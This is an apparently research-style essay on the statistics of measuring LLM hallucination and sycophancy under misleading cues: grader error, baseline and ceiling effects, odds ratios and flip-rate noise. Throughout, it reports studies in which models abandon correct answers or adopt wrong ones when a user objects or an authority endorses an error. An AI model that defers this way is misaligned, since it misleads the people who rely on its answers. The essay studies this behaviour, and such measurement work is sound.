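Graders with the same accuracy can produce very different hallucination rates. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared gpt-6-sol, a general language model, with models that only choose between fixed labels. On 2,675 replies based on a supplied text, gpt-6-sol and a model called pplx both had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of about 82.7%. But gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the other replies, while pplx missed 31.5% and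 wrongly flagged 3.2%. If 12% of a model's replies were hallucinations, the measured rate would be about 37% with gpt-6-sol as the grader and about 11% with pplx.

The grader in FalseCite may have been less accurate than either. If GPT-4.1 had a sensitivity and specificity of 75.2%, it would report a 24.8% hallucination rate for a model that never hallucinated. It reported 23.97% for GPT-4o-mini without citations, so its specificity on those replies must have been at least slightly higher. With errors at the HaluEval level, the 40-point increase for random citations would mean a true increase of nearly 80 points. The true increase could be much closer to 40 points if the grader was more accurate on FalseCite, or lower if implausible citations caused false alarms.

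The formula also limits how much of Haiku's 32.13% can come from random grading errors. The same grader flagged only 12.53% of Gemma 4 31B's replies to uncited true claims as hallucinations. If the grader is at least as likely to flag a hallucination as a sound reply, it wrongly flagged at most 12.53% of Gemma's sound replies. If it wrongly flagged no larger a share of Haiku's sound replies, at least 22% of Haiku's replies were real hallucinations. The true rate could be lower only if Haiku more often gave replies that the grader mislabeled, such as requests for context.

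Grader error can also make a citation appear to increase hallucination when it doesn't. Suppose a model hallucinates in 12% of its replies both with and without a citation, and the grader catches 90% of those hallucinations in both cases. Without a citation, the grader wrongly flags 5% of the other replies. With one, it mistakes some sound remarks about the source for denials and wrongly flags 15%. The measured hallucination rate rises from 15.2% without a citation to 24.0% with one.

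### A grader that is weaker in one field

A grader may make more errors in some fields than in others. Fiedler (2026) measured this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using MMLU-Pro exam questions. Two models graded the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without seeing the final answers or an answer key. The table shows how accurately one grader, Gemma 4 31B, judged Gemma 3's reasoning. The last two columns, calculated with the formula, show what this grader would report if the true error rate were 20% in every subject, and if that rate then rose by 20 points.

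| Subject | Wrong answers caught | Right answers passed | Reported rate for a true 20% | Reported rise for a true 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 76% | 88% | 25% | 13 |
| Biology | 44% | 75% | 29% | 4 |
| Law | 62% | 77% | 31% | 8 |
| Engineering | 89% | 48% | 60% | 7 |

Engineering would appear to have more than twice the error rate of math, although the true rates are the same. A cue with the same effect in every subject would appear about three times as strong in math as in biology. The estimates for the grader are imprecise, especially in biology, but its overall quality differs between math and law by more than the margins of error.

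A weak grader can also make models look more accurate in a field than they are. In law, both of Fiedler's graders overstated the models' accuracy. One of them, Mistral Large, identified only 28% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 34% of Qwen 2.5's.

The same problem could affect the comparison between law and general knowledge in AuthorityBench. Suppose citations raise the true hallucination rate from 10% to 30% in both fields, and the grader has a specificity of 95% in both. If the grader catches 95% of hallucinations in general knowledge, the measured rate rises from 14% to 32%. If it catches only half of them in law, perhaps because a denial is harder to spot in a long legal reply, the measured rate rises from 9.5% to 18.5%. Law then has a lower measured baseline and half the increase, which resembles what Khurana and colleagues report.

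Grader error probably doesn't explain the whole difference, however. The lift in law was often too small to be statistically significant. Grading errors could almost erase a true lift as large as the one in general knowledge only if the grader could barely tell legal replies with hallucinations from those without. Qwen3-8B probably did better than that because, unlike Fiedler's graders, it had the correct labels. Its sensitivity and specificity in each field would show whether it did, but the published agreement figures combine all four fields.

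### Correcting for grader error

Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*h* = (measured rate + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

When a grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, correcting for its errors reduces a measured hallucination rate of 19.6% to the true rate of 12%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt this correction to language models that grade other models.

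The correction requires a sample of replies labeled by both people and the grader, with enough hallucinations to estimate sensitivity and enough other replies to estimate specificity. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the grader passes 90% of right answers and catches 70% of wrong ones. Getting the 95% confidence interval below 10 percentage points then takes about 200 human labels, even if the grader labels an unlimited number of other replies. Khurana and colleagues have human labels for 1,500 outputs, or about 375 per field if they are evenly spread. That could be enough for a rough correction in each field, but not for each model in each field.

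The grader must also do better than chance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the correction doesn't work if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. Such a grader is equally likely to mark a hallucination and a sound reply as false, so its labels contain no information about the true rate. When the sum is only slightly above 1, the formula divides by a very small number, so small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result.

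The correction also works only if the grader's error rates are the same in the human-labeled sample as in the replies being scored. In Fiedler's biology results, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw labels from the grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Fiedler then corrected both scores using the grader's error rates on Qwen 2.5 alone, which put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points. The correction increased the error because the grader was much less reliable on Gemma 3's replies.

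A study of misleading cues could make the same mistake by estimating grader error only on replies without a cue. In the earlier example where a citation lowered the grader's specificity, the measured lift was 8.8 points although the true lift was zero. Correcting both rates with the specificity for uncited replies would raise the false lift to about 10 points. Researchers therefore need separate human labels for replies with and without the cue, and for each model and field they want to compare.

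Fiedler got better results with PPI++, which starts from human labels on some of a model's own replies and adjusts the estimate using the grader's labels on the rest. It gives the grader's labels less weight when the grader is worse. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

Relying on human labels alone is sometimes better. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies. For the same number of human labels, none of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

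All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the raters count requests for clarification as false answers, as they first did in Sadi and colleagues' study, the corrected rate will include them.

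## How baselines, floors and ceilings change the size of an effect

A citation that adds 8 points to one model's hallucination rate may have influenced that model as strongly as a citation that adds 23 points to another's. The increase, or lift, depends on the baseline rate as well as the cue, and baseline rates differ widely between models and fields. Lifts can therefore be hard to compare even when the grading is perfect.

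### One push from three baselines

The odds of a false answer are the hallucination rate divided by the share of all other replies. At a rate of 90%, the odds are 9 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of this ratio. They are zero at a rate of 50% and have no upper or lower limit, so a cue can add the same amount to them from any baseline. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The table shows the effects of a cue that adds 1 and a cue that subtracts 1.

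| Baseline rate | After a rise of 1 | Lift | After a fall of 1 | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | +7.5 | 1.9% | −3.1 |
| 50% | 73.1% | +23.1 | 26.9% | −23.1 |
| 90% | 96.1% | +6.1 | 76.8% | −13.2 |

A baseline rate of 90% can rise by at most 10 points, so no cue could raise it by 23.1 points. This is a ceiling effect. A floor effect is the same distortion at the bottom of the scale, where a rate of 5% can't fall by more than 5 points. A 5% rate has plenty of room to rise, but its lift is only 7.5 points because the odds were low to begin with and are still low after being multiplied by 2.72.

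A grader's errors can raise the floor above 0% and lower the ceiling below 100%. If a grader catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of replies that contain none, the measured hallucination rate will stay between about 10% and 90%.

Researchers can describe a change from a baseline rate *p*₀ to a new rate *p*₁ in at least four ways.

| Measure | Formula for a rise | Question it answers |
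|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point change (lift) | *p*₁ − *p*₀ | How many more false answers are there per 100 questions? |
| Relative change | (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₀ | By what proportion does the number of false answers grow? |
| Share of headroom | (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀) | How much of the possible rise took place? |
| Odds ratio | [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] | How strong was the push, if cues act on the odds? |

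When the rate falls, the headroom is the baseline rate *p*₀, so the share of headroom equals the relative fall. For a rise of 1 in log-odds, the relative change is 150% from a baseline of 5%, 46% from 50% and 7% from 90%, while the share of headroom is 8%, 46% and 61%. The same change in log-odds therefore looks largest from 5% when measured as relative change, from 50% in percentage points and from 90% as a share of headroom.

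A hospital needs the change in percentage points to estimate how many more errors to expect, but comparing how strongly a citation affects two models requires something closer to the odds ratio.

Relative change also depends on whether the researcher counts wrong answers or right ones. If a model's error rate rises from 1% to 2%, its errors double, but its accuracy falls from 99% to 98%, a relative drop of about 1%. The odds ratio doesn't have this problem, because counting right answers instead of wrong ones only inverts it.

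*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) reports absolute and relative losses in accuracy separately. The researchers gave 20 counterintuitive probability problems to eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and then added a user's wrong answer to the prompt. Average accuracy without the wrong answer was 59%. The average relative loss was 11% when the user gave only the answer, 7% when the user added a faulty argument written by the researchers, and 34% when the argument came from another model's mistaken solution.

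The largest loss in their abstract, "up to 34%", is an average relative loss, though a reader could take it for a loss in percentage points or for the worst result of any model. A model with 84% accuracy, the best in the study, would lose about 29 percentage points from a 34% relative loss, while a model with 40% accuracy would lose about 14.

Avena and colleagues found that, in absolute terms, a model's accuracy without the suggestion was a poor predictor of how well it would resist one. Each model gave 80 answers per condition, but these came from only 20 problems answered four times each, so chance could move a single model's accuracy by several points.

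### How firmly a model holds an answer

Odds ratios measure a cue's strength well only if cues change the odds by a similar factor from different starting points. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 versions of older open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared the models' probabilities for each option of a multiple-choice question with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question.

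They call the advantage of the model's own answer over the suggested one the gap:

gap = ln *p*(own answer) − ln *p*(suggested answer)

The push is how much the suggestion shrinks this gap. Suppose a model gives its own answer 80% and the suggested answer 10%, so the gap is 2.08. After the suggestion, the probabilities are 45% and 40%, and the gap is 0.12. The push is 1.96, and the model keeps its answer. If the probabilities had started at 60% and 20%, the gap would have been 1.10, and the same push would have changed the answer.

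Within each model, the push varied by no more than a factor of two or three between the questions where its confidence was lowest and highest. Over the same range, the gap grew several-fold and the share of changed answers fell steeply. For this kind of cue, then, odds are a fairly good scale for measuring the effect, and the share of changed answers mostly reflects the size of the initial gaps.

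Training a base model to become an assistant made the typical gap two to twenty times as large. The assistants therefore changed fewer answers than the base models, even though the suggestions pushed them at least as hard. A low flip rate can simply mean that a model's answers are harder to change, including the wrong ones.

This may explain why, in *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (Ranaldi and Pucci, 2023), the more accurate of the GPT, Llama 2 and Mistral models tested followed users' wrong hints less often. Ranaldi and Pucci concluded that these models were self-confident. But the models may also have had larger gaps, in which case the hints could have pushed them just as hard.

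The pattern did not hold when Yao and colleagues sent the same sentence as a reply to the model's answer. The trained versions of OLMo-2 abandoned even their firmest answers every time, and those of Llama 3.1 and Mistral did so nearly every time. Qwen2.5 still abandoned far fewer firm answers than loose ones. An odds ratio would describe Qwen2.5's behavior reasonably well, but it can't measure how strongly the reply affects a model that always abandons its answer.

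Matching two fields on their average baseline rates is not enough to compare a cue's effect if one field has many uncertain questions and the other has mostly questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of a false answer on every question in one test. In another test, the chance is 5% on half the questions and 95% on the rest, so both baseline rates are 50%. If a cue adds 1 to the log-odds on every question, the rate rises to 73.1% in the first test but only to 55.3% in the second. The odds ratios calculated from these overall rates are 2.72 and 1.24, even though the cue had the same strength on every question.

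Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured the effect of uncertainty in much newer models. They asked 240 moral questions and drew 21 answers to each from every model. A user then stated the opposite opinion, and they measured whether the answers changed, not whether they were right. In a panel of ten models, the user's opinion changed answers 39.7 percentage points more often when at least 4 of the 21 original answers had differed from the rest than when all 21 had agreed.

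For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on the ten questions it was most uncertain about and 25.5 points over all 240. In the three models that the opinion moved most, questions with unanimous answers still accounted for about half of the total effect because there were so many of them. A test with more borderline questions would have made the same models look far more easily swayed.

### Three published comparisons on other scales

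Some earlier results look different on other scales. The table covers suppression on false claims with fabricated citations, the effect of a top-ranked expert's wrong endorsement on one model, and the effect of random citations on three models. All rates are error rates.

| Model and test | Without cue | With cue | Points | Share of headroom | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, false claims | 39.9% | 26.0% | −13.9 | 35% | 0.53 |
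| Claude Haiku 4.5, false claims | 17.0% | 10.5% | −6.5 | 38% | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, medicine | 45.7% | 81.3% | +35.6 | 66% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, algebra | 72.4% | 95.2% | +22.8 | 83% | 7.6 |
| Falcon-7B, FalseCite | 62.5% | 77.9% | +15.5 | 41% | 2.1 |
| Mistral-7B, FalseCite | 34.6% | 53.3% | +18.7 | 29% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, FalseCite | 24.0% | 63.6% | +39.7 | 52% | 5.5 |

In the suppression figures from Khurana and colleagues, the citations lowered Llama's error rate by about twice as many percentage points as Haiku's. But Llama's error rate was more than twice as high to begin with, and Haiku's fell by a slightly larger proportion. The odds ratios are nearly equal. If each of Haiku's rates comes from about 3,750 prompts, a quarter of the sample, the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from about 0.50 to 0.65, which includes Llama's odds ratio.

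Llama's baseline comes from the 15,000-prompt sample, but its fall comes from the full dataset. This difference has little effect here, because moving the baseline by a point in either direction would change the odds ratio by less than 0.01.

Converting to odds ratios also reorders some of the increases on true claims. Haiku had a larger increase than Gemma 4 31B (15 points against 10) but a smaller odds ratio (1.9 against 2.1). DeepSeek V3.2 had the smallest increase of the seven models, but its odds ratio of 1.30 was slightly above those of Gemma 3 4B (1.27) and Phi-4 Mini (1.22). These three odds ratios are too close to rank with any confidence.

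The endorsement figures come from Mammen and colleagues, who had a physician endorse wrong answers to medical questions and a professor endorse wrong answers to algebra problems. The model's accuracy fell by 35.6 points in medicine, from 54.3% to 18.7%, and by 22.8 points in algebra, from 27.6% to 4.8%. The effect is larger in medicine when measured in points, but larger in algebra when measured by odds ratio or as a share of the original accuracy (83% against 66%). Errors rose by 78% in medicine and 31% in algebra, so the effect is again larger in medicine by that measure.

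The model could not have lost 35.6 points in algebra, as it did in medicine, because it had only 27.6 points to lose. Picking at random among five options would give an accuracy of about 20%, so most of those 27.6 points were probably luck. If the model either answers a question reliably or picks at random among the options, it answered about 9.5% of the algebra questions reliably and another 18.1% correctly by chance. Of the 22.8 points it lost in algebra, as few as 4.7 could have come from reliable answers. In medicine, if each question had four options, it answered about 39% reliably and 15% correctly by chance, so at least 20 of the 35.6 points came from reliable answers. The medical result is therefore much better evidence that the model lost correct answers that were not lucky guesses, even though the relative loss was smaller in medicine.

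The floor also hides much of the effect of rank in algebra. A high-school student's endorsement of a wrong answer had already reduced the model's accuracy to 6.7%, so replacing the student with a professor could lower it by at most 6.7 points. The actual drop was 1.9 points, whereas in medicine, replacing a first-year student with a physician lowered accuracy by 33.7 points. The floor explains only part of this difference. If rank had changed the odds of a correct answer by the same factor in algebra as in medicine, accuracy in algebra would have fallen by about 5 points.

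Researchers can check for a floor by changing the baseline. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B gave in to a user's wrong answer at most 4.7% of the time on multiple-choice questions, which left little room for a change in wording to lower the rate. On free-form questions it gave in 35.6% of the time, so the rate had room to rise or fall. Naming a specific answer still affected it less than the other models, so the floor did not explain the small effect.

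In the FalseCite results of Mao and colleagues, citations raised GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate the most, by 39.7 points, but its rate also had the most room to rise. Falcon-7B's rate could not have risen that much even if every reply had become a hallucination. If citations had multiplied the odds of hallucination by 5.5 in all three models, as they did in GPT-4o-mini, Falcon-7B's rate would have risen by about 28 points and Mistral-7B's by about 40. Both rose by far less, so room to rise doesn't explain the gap between GPT-4o-mini and the other two.

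The ranking of Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B depends on the measure. Mistral-7B had the larger lift, but Falcon-7B's lift was a larger share of its headroom, and their odds ratios are almost the same.

The size of the effect also depends on how unclear replies are counted. The grader was unsure about between 4% and 14% of these two models' replies, and the table counts those replies as headroom. A stricter calculation measures the percentage fall in replies graded as sound when the citation was added. The fall was 45% for Mistral-7B and 52% for both Falcon-7B and GPT-4o-mini, the models with the largest and smallest baselines in the study.

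### Differences that no scale can remove

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when a citation raises errors more in one field than in another. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, examined such results in psychology, where researchers often measure memory by the share of correct responses. He argued that this share matters only as a measure of something unobserved, such as the strength of a memory. A researcher who doesn't know how the share relates to the unobserved quantity can't tell whether an interaction is real or comes from the scale.

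Some interactions are removable, meaning that they disappear if the researcher stretches or compresses the scale without changing the order of the values. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) warn in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* that such interactions don't support unambiguous conclusions about the underlying process. For example, percentage-point increases of different sizes from baselines of 5%, 50% and 90% can become equal when the rates are converted to log-odds.

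Rescaling the rates can't remove an interaction that involves a crossover. In one kind of crossover, a cue raises one rate and lowers another. Fabricated citations lowered Llama 3.1 8B's error rate on false claims and raised Gemma 3 4B's, and no rescaling could make those effects equal. In another kind, two rates change places. In FalseCite, GPT-4o-mini's rate was lower than Mistral-7B's without the citations (24.0% against 34.6%) and higher with them (63.6% against 53.3%). Its increase spanned Mistral-7B's entire increase and extended beyond it at both ends, so the citations affected GPT-4o-mini more on any scale that keeps the values in order.

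GPT-4o-mini's lead over Falcon-7B is less secure. It had the lower rate both with and without citations, so the rates could be rescaled to make the effect of citations equal for both models. For the same reason, rescaling could remove the difference in effects between medicine and algebra, and between Llama and Haiku.

With fabricated citations, GPT 5.4 mini's rate on true claims in AuthorityBench rose from 17.6% to 37.3%, while Gemma 3 4B's rose from 20.0% to 24.1%. GPT 5.4 mini started lower and ended higher, so apart from sampling and grading error, the citations affected it more on any scale that keeps the rates in order. This supports the narrow claim that a larger or newer model isn't always more resistant.

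Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, call an interaction interpretable when only a real difference in the underlying effects could produce it, regardless of how the measure relates to those effects. Researchers studying misleading cues often claim that one model or field is more susceptible than another based on a difference in percentage points between rates that never cross. Such claims are not interpretable by this standard.

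### Do low baselines protect law?

If a misleading cue multiplies the odds of an error, it can add fewer percentage points when the baseline is low. Tripling the odds raises an error rate of 10% to 25%, or 15 points, but raises a rate of 35% to about 62%, or 27 points. If citations act on the odds in this way, that could explain why they raised errors least in law, which Khurana and colleagues suggest is partly because low baselines "constrain upward movement". A low baseline does not itself limit the rise in points, since a rate of 10% can rise by 90 points.

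A low baseline alone does not explain why fabricated citations had so little effect on legal claims. When true general-knowledge claims had fabricated citations, Llama 3.1 8B's error rate rose from an estimated 22% to 77.9%, which multiplies the odds of an error by about 12.5. The same change in odds would raise a legal baseline of 5% by about 35 points and a baseline of 1% by about 10. The full dataset has about 15,000 true legal claims with fabricated citations, so a 10-point increase would be easy to detect. The increase would be under 1 point only if the legal baseline were below 0.1%. The citations must therefore have had a weaker measured effect on the odds in law. The difference could come from the subject, the form of the claims or the grading.

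With each field's baseline, we could also tell whether any rescaling would make the effects in law and general knowledge equal. If Llama's error rate on true legal claims rose from 5% to 7%, a scale could equalize them only by stretching low rates far more than log-odds do. If it rose from 30% to 32%, the increase would fall entirely within the range covered by the increase for general knowledge, so no scale could make the two equal.

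For medicine, Khurana and colleagues say that the effects follow each model's available headroom. This implies that a model with a low baseline should have a larger lift, which is the opposite of their explanation for law. Both can be true if citations act on the odds, because the largest lift then comes from a baseline somewhere in the middle. If a cue multiplies the odds by *k*, that baseline is

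*p*₀ = 1 / (1 + √*k*)

For *k* = 3, the lift grows as the baseline rises to about 37%, then shrinks as the baseline rises further. The two explanations would be compatible if baselines were mostly below this point in law and above it in medicine.

They also describe the apparent suppression in science as a floor-effect artifact, but it occurred in models with high baselines, whose rates had ample room to fall. Those rates may be close to the ceiling, which could hide a rise but couldn't turn one into a fall. A floor effect would limit suppression in a model such as Gemma 4 31B, whose error rate on uncited false claims was 11.2% and so could not have fallen by 13.9 points, as Llama's did.

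Regression to the mean could better explain the falls in science. An unusually high measured rate is partly due to luck, so a second measurement will tend to be lower even if nothing has changed. The smaller sample contains about 930 science prompts for each combination of true or false claim and real or fabricated citation. If seven models had the same true rate of 50% and each baseline came from 930 prompts, the highest measured baseline would be about 2 points too high on average. Luck could explain a fall of that size, but a much larger fall would need another cause.

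Distraction could produce a larger fall. If a citation made one reply in five no better than a coin toss, a rate of 70% would fall to 66%, while a rate of 10% would rise to 18%. The citation would then appear to suppress hallucination when the baseline is high and amplify it when the baseline is low, even though it had not made the model more careful. Testing the same claims with an irrelevant sentence in place of the citation would show how much of the change comes from distraction.

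Khurana and colleagues report Cohen's *d* as well as percentage-point changes, but *d* also depends on the baseline, because it divides by the standard deviation, which is smaller near 0% and 100%. A rise from 5% to 15% gives a *d* of 0.34, while a rise from 45% to 55% gives 0.20. Equal shifts in log-odds don't give equal values of *d* either, so a *d* of 1.35 in general knowledge and a much smaller one in law can't be compared without their baselines.

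### Answers that change without a cue

The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after a cue. Some of these flips might have happened without the cue, because a model may give a different answer when asked again. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It gets about 80 right the first time. If a researcher asks those 80 again with no cue, the model will get about 16 wrong, a baseline flip rate of 20%.

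The model's overall accuracy doesn't change, because the second time it will get about 16 of the 20 questions it first got wrong right. The lift is therefore zero, although a fifth of the initially correct answers flipped. This is regression to the mean again, because choosing only the questions the model answered correctly means choosing the ones where it was lucky.

The amount of noise depends on how the model's uncertainty is spread across questions. If the model always got 80 questions right and the other 20 wrong, no answers would flip. If it always got half the questions right and had a 60% chance on each of the others, accuracy would still be 80%, but the flip rate would be 15%. A noise estimate from one study therefore can't correct a flip rate from another unless the models and questions are similar.

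Kumar and Chopra count a flip only when the model adopts the wrong answer given in the cue, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If there are four options and errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the 20% would shrink to about 7%.

A better solution is to measure the noise and subtract it. Huang and Zhang replay a conversation in which the model has already answered, once with the user's objection and once without it, and count only the difference. In the example above, if a cue lowered the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 60%, the flip rate would be 40%. Subtracting the 20% that would flip without the cue leaves 20 points, the same as the lift. On their hardest arithmetic questions, up to 26% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers changed without any objection.

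They also replaced the model's usual answer in the conversation with one it gave only occasionally. When the user then disagreed, nine of ten models moved 32 to 77 points further back towards their usual answer than they did without the objection. What the user said made little difference. A researcher who saw only the first and last answers could easily mistake this return for deference.

Noise can account for most of an apparent effect. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examines how often models change their answers when the options are reordered. Only gpt-6-luna changed its answers clearly more often after reordering than when the same question was repeated unchanged.

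The study also shows that accuracy limits this kind of flip rate. A model that changes its answer when the options are reordered must be wrong in at least one order, so a very accurate model can't change many answers. With *K* options and accuracy *A*, the highest possible flip rate is *K*(1 − *A*), or 100% if that is lower. For four options and 90% accuracy, the maximum is 40%. Dividing the flip rate by this maximum gives a fairer comparison between models of different accuracy.

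Reading answers from a model's probabilities, as Mammen and colleagues do, removes random variation between runs, but adding any sentence to the prompt can still change the answer when the top options are close. Yao and colleagues found that the neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. A prompt with no added sentence is therefore a poor baseline for measuring the effect of authority, because the difference also includes the effect of mentioning the option.

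### What a fair comparison reports

Most of these problems would be easier to detect if researchers published counts as well as rates. The next table gives invented counts for one model in one field. The model answers the same 1,000 questions three times, twice without a cue and then once with a cue.

| First answer | Questions | Wrong when asked again without a cue | Wrong with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
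| Right | 800 | 60 | 200 |
| Wrong | 200 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 360 |

These counts give a lift of 16 points, a relative rise in errors of 80%, a loss of 20% of the headroom and an odds ratio of 2.25. The flip rate is 25%, but 7.5 points of that would have occurred without the cue. The cue also prevented some corrections, since 40 wrong answers became right with it and 60 without it. A results table should list abstentions in a separate column and, for a multiple-choice test, include the score that guessing would give.

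Researchers who compare fields should publish such a table for each one, with separate results for each model and for cues that support true and false answers. Combining true and false answers can hide large effects, because a single flip rate includes both corrections and new mistakes. In an arithmetic test by Huang and Zhang, a user's disagreement made Claude Sonnet 4.6 give up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, usually after reworking the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead gave up right answers about 16 points more often than wrong ones.

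Researchers could repeat each question to estimate how uncertain the model is, then compare fields on questions of similar certainty. They would need many repetitions because, as Huang and Zhang point out, even after 21 identical answers, the chance that the next one will differ could be as high as 13%.

Finally, the analysis should cover more than one scale. *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control*, a study of working memory, repeated its analysis with several transformations of response time because a change of scale could have removed its interactions, and it reached the same conclusions each time. For hallucination rates, a reasonable minimum is to report both percentage points and log-odds, with confidence intervals. If the two scales rank the fields' vulnerability differently, a lawyer or doctor who wants to know how many extra errors to expect should still use percentage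 points.
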